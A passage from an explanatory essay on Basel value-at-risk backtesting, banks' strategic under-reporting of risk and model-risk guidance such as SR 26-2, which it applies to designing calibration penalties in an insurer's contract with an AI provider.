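A bank in the red zone has even less room to argue. The Committee allowed one excuse, that a major change in markets had caused many exceptions for the same reason, and only in "the most extraordinary circumstances". The Covid pandemic met that description, and in 2020 the EU changed its law to let supervisors disregard exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from a fault in the bank's model.

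Even an accurate model has a 68% chance of entering the middle zone at least once in ten years, and supervisors count exceptions every quarter, which raises the chance further. The count also does not reflect the timing or size of losses. Ten exceptions in two weeks have the same effect on the multiplier as ten spread over a year, although the cluster suggests that the model reacts too slowly.

### What the multiplier doesn't deter

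A bank that understates its VaR gets more exceptions and a higher multiplier, but the multiplier applies to a smaller VaR. The following calculation uses the 1996 scale and assumes that daily trading results are independent and normally distributed. It expresses VaR and capital in standard deviations of the daily result.

| Days covered by the reported VaR | Reported VaR | Average multiplier | Average capital |
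|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.33 | 3.05 | 7.10 |
| 98% | 2.05 | 3.32 | 6.82 |
| 97% | 1.88 | 3.63 | 6.83 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 3.94 | 6.49 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 4.00 | 5.13 |

On these assumptions, reporting VaR honestly costs a bank more than any other policy in the table. Raising the multiplier by 0.40 would offset the gain from understating VaR if the test always caught a bank whose VaR covers 98% of days, but such a bank stays in the green zone 44% of the time. Once the multiplier has reached 4, understating VaR further adds no penalty.

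The main deterrent is the supervisor's power to withdraw permission to use the model. Under the current standard, a trading desk loses that permission automatically if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. The bank must then calculate that desk's capital with the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators. If a warranty for an AI model caps the provider's payments, it needs a similar backstop, because a provider that has reached the cap has no financial reason to improve.

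### Adoption in the US, the EU and the UK

None of these three jurisdictions has yet moved its banks to the scale that starts at 1.50, although Canada and Japan began applying the new market-risk rules in 2024. US banks still work under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Weighted Assets—Market Risk* (2013). The Code of Federal Regulations' *VaR-based measure* (2014), an earlier edition of the parallel rules for banks under the Federal Reserve, has the same multipliers as the 1996 framework, from 3.00 to 4.00. The multiplier changes automatically each quarter unless the Federal Reserve notifies the bank in writing of a different action.

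The US version also requires a bank to keep two years of daily forecasts and results for each important part of its portfolio. For each day, the record must include the probability that the bank's model gave to a result at least as bad as the one that occurred. A supervisor can use those probabilities to check calibration over the whole range of outcomes, as in the tests of German wind forecasts, and not only at the 1% level.

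In March 2026 US regulators proposed new rules in the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule*. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher's summary, *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a standardised formula would become the default, and a bank could use its own models only with its supervisor's approval and only for trading desks where they were robust enough. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

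The EU has postponed its version to January 2027. Its next step may soften the effect. *EU plans bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules, draft shows* (Roux, 2026) describes a plan to cancel out increases in capital with a separate multiplier for each bank, adjustable over three years. The Council of the EU expects the UK to apply the standardised formula from 2027 and the rules on internal models from 2028.

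Competition partly explains these delays, since no jurisdiction wants its banks to face stricter rules than their rivals. A private contract is easier to put into effect, because only two parties have to agree and neither can postpone it alone.

### How banks responded to the test

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for signs that banks understated their VaR to save capital. They used 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe, covering 2002 to 2013. A calibrated bank should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter however risky its trading, because a riskier bank should report a higher VaR.

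The banks' errors went in different directions at different times and nearly cancelled out, as the errors in the wind forecasts at Schwerin did. The banks averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013, but their overall average of 0.54 looks like good calibration.

Begley and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation drop in a bank's equity capital led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after accounting for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all banks in the same quarter. They estimate that this corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low, which would cut the bank's capital requirement for trading risk by a fifth. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the same drop in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

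Banks with less capital might just have had worse models. To separate incentive from skill, Begley and colleagues used the jump in the penalty between four and five exceptions. A bank with fewer than five has a strong reason to stay there, because a fifth brings a higher multiplier and closer scrutiny. A bank that expects to have five or more anyway has less to lose from another exception. The quality of a bank's model should not change suddenly between four and five exceptions.

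Banks that could expect to stay in the green zone averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while those heading for the yellow zone averaged 2.38. The gap remained when Begley and colleagues compared only banks closer to the boundary between the zones (0.50 against 2.48). In a regression with the same controls as before, low capital also had a stronger effect among banks heading for the yellow zone (p = 0.06).

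This evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests, because only 24 observations were on the yellow side. Exceptions also tend to cluster, so a bank with several in recent months may well have more soon, even if it reports honestly. The link between capital and exceptions in the full sample is more convincing.

Other studies found that banks erred in the opposite direction. Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien found that VaR figures at six large US banks in the late 1990s tended to be too high. Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang found only two exceptions in 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks between 1999 and 2005, when a calibrated VaR would have produced about 74. Overstating VaR is a reasonable response to a penalty that jumps at five exceptions, especially when a bank has plenty of capital.

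Some of these errors probably came from historical simulation, a method many banks use that applies the market movements of the past few years to today's portfolio. The resulting VaR is too low when a crisis begins and too high after it ends. O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń later compared banks' VaR figures with those from a simple statistical model that adjusts quickly to recent volatility. The simple model was more accurate before the 2007–2009 crisis, and its exceptions did not cluster during the crisis.

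Banks also have a lot of freedom to choose a method. In 2013 the Basel Committee reported that when 15 banks were asked to model identical portfolios, the highest capital figure for the most diversified portfolio was more than twice the lowest. Begley and colleagues found that reported VaR followed past market volatility less closely when a bank was short of capital, which suggests that some banks used this freedom to reduce the capital they had to hold.

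In January 2012, a new model at JPMorgan Chase halved the value at risk (VaR) of its Chief Investment Office from $132 million to $66 million. A spreadsheet in the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile. The office later lost about $6.2 billion. Under an AI contract, a new version that makes the provider's results look much better deserves the same checks as one that makes them look worse, whether or not anyone intended an error.

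### Default probabilities

Banks can also use internal models to set capital for loans. They estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year and enter it into a formula set by regulators. The Code of Federal Regulations requires banks to compare their estimates with outcomes from "a sample period not used in model development", much as the insurer has to keep some closed claims away from its provider.

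Default probability estimates are harder to check than VaR because defaults are few and tend to cluster. Suppose a bank gives 1,000 companies a default probability of 1% each. If defaults were independent, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject that figure when 16 or more companies defaulted, and it would detect a true rate of 2% about 85% of the time.

But companies share an economy. The usual model assumes that each borrower's financial health depends partly on a common factor. In a large portfolio, the share of borrowers that default in a year is then

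$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,Z}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

where *p* is the average default probability, *Z* is the state of the economy (a standard bell-curve variable), ρ is the correlation between borrowers' financial health, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. With a correlation of 12%, the low end of the range in the Basel formula for large companies, the cutoff of 16 defaults would produce false alarms in about one year in five. Restoring the 5% rate means raising the cutoff to about 32 defaults, and a bank with a true rate of 2% would then pass about 80% of the time. More borrowers would barely help, because they all experience the same economy. The bank needs more years of data.

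Some loan portfolios have no defaults. If 200 borrowers all repay, the true default rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence and assuming independence. Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche proposed in 2005 that banks use such upper limits as their estimates. Similarly, if an AI provider promises 99.9% accuracy because its system answered 200 out of 200 questions correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5% under the same assumptions.

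Basel rules also require banks to add a margin of conservatism to the estimate to reflect how wrong it might be. The European Banking Authority's 2017 guidelines list three sources of uncertainty that the margin should cover: faults in the data or method, changes in how the bank lends, and sampling error. The margin deliberately miscalibrates the estimate in the safe direction, so the bank has to hold more capital.

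An AI provider would not pay for its own caution in this way, because the insurer pays for the extra reviews. The contract would therefore still need the minimum volume of high-confidence decisions or the required improvement in Brier score.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied how German banks used the freedom they gained in 2007 to assess loans with their own models. Banks moved their loans over in stages, so one bank could have some loans under its own models and others under fixed rules. The models underestimated default probabilities by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Yet the banks charged higher interest on these loans than on those under the fixed rules, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk.

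The financial crisis could explain some unexpected defaults, but not the higher interest rates. Matthew Plosser and João Santos found a similar pattern among US banks that had lent to the same borrower as part of a group. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. An insurer could make both kinds of comparison by sending the same claims to a second provider and by asking its own provider to price a warranty on each confidence level. A provider that states 95% confidence but prices the warranty as if one decision in ten were wrong has revealed that it expects to be right only about 90% of the time.

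### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Counting exceptions works for trading losses, but a bank has hundreds of other models whose outcomes are rare or slow to appear. In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued guidance on process that covered these models. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 11-7, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017.

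The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", which meant that someone other than a model's developers should examine the model critically, with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough influence to get them fixed. The guidance also called for outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened. Banks were to apply the same principles to models they bought, ask vendors for test results, and plan for a vendor withdrawing its model.

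The three agencies replaced this guidance on April 17, 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and outcomes analysis. If a model's errors persistently exceed the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. The guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still advises banks to have vendor models validated, internally or by outsiders, and to keep comparing the models' results with outcomes.

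The new text is a much weaker enforcement tool. It "does not set forth enforceable standards", and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that reason. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. Banks are supposed to decide for themselves how to control them. The guidance therefore covers a bank's traditional credit-scoring model but not a language model that reads loan applications. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

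In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's banking supervisor, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limits on models with known weaknesses. A named senior manager must take responsibility for the whole framework.

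SS1/23 as published did not exclude generative AI. It is also not law, but the PRA can require more capital or order an outside review if a bank controls its models poorly. A US bank that buys a language model now has more reason to put validation rights in its contract, because its supervisor no longer provides a standard the bank can cite when a vendor refuses.

### What a private contract can copy

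The zones are easy to adapt to AI calibration. Suppose that each month the insurer labels 400 decisions marked 90%. Applying the Basel Committee's probability rules to a model that is right exactly 90% of the time gives the following zones.

| Errors among 400 decisions | Zone | Chance if accuracy is 90% | Chance if accuracy is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | Green | 94% | 7% |
| 50–63 | Amber | 6% | 62% |
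| 64 or more | Red | About 0.01% | 31% |

The contract could give the provider 15 days to explain an amber result by citing a reason from a short permitted list, such as the insurer having corrupted a batch of files. A red result could trigger payment without further argument, and a missing confidence figure could count as an error.

The percentages used to penalize banks would be too small for the insurer's contract. An increase of 13% to 33% matters to a bank because its trading capital is large. Begley and colleagues put the average requirement for the banks they studied at $1.67 billion in 2008, so a red result would have added more than $550 million. The same percentages of the insurer's $20,000 monthly fee come to between $2,700 and $6,700. Even at the bottom of the amber zone, 12.5% of decisions are wrong, which over 6,000 decisions costs the insurer $30,000 more than the promise allows.

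Bank regulation and the AI contract also differ in who receives the money. Extra capital stays in the bank, so the supervisor gains nothing by finding another exception. The insurer would collect the provider's payment, so it should not decide whether an explanation is good enough. The independent expert described earlier could decide, but only if the contract gives her access to both sides' records, whereas a bank supervisor can demand such records by law.

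Supervisors can also compare banks. If most banks have exceptions in the same week, the market is the likely cause, but if only one does, its model is probably bad. The insurer sees only its own results, but it could require the provider to tell the expert, in confidence, whether the same model became overconfident for other customers. The provider may have promised those customers confidentiality, so it would need their permission or a way to report the results without naming them.

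The power to withdraw permission is the hardest to reproduce, because a bank can't choose another supervisor but a provider can refuse to renew its contract. The insurer can still copy the rule for trading desks by treating each type of claim separately. If flood decisions fall into the red zone, it could send all of them to human reviewers until the provider passes a new test. Reviewing the 1,500 flood decisions each month costs $45,000, more than twice the provider's whole fee, so the provider is unlikely to agree to pay all of it. It might agree to give up its fee on those claims, and the insurer should be free to move them to another provider.
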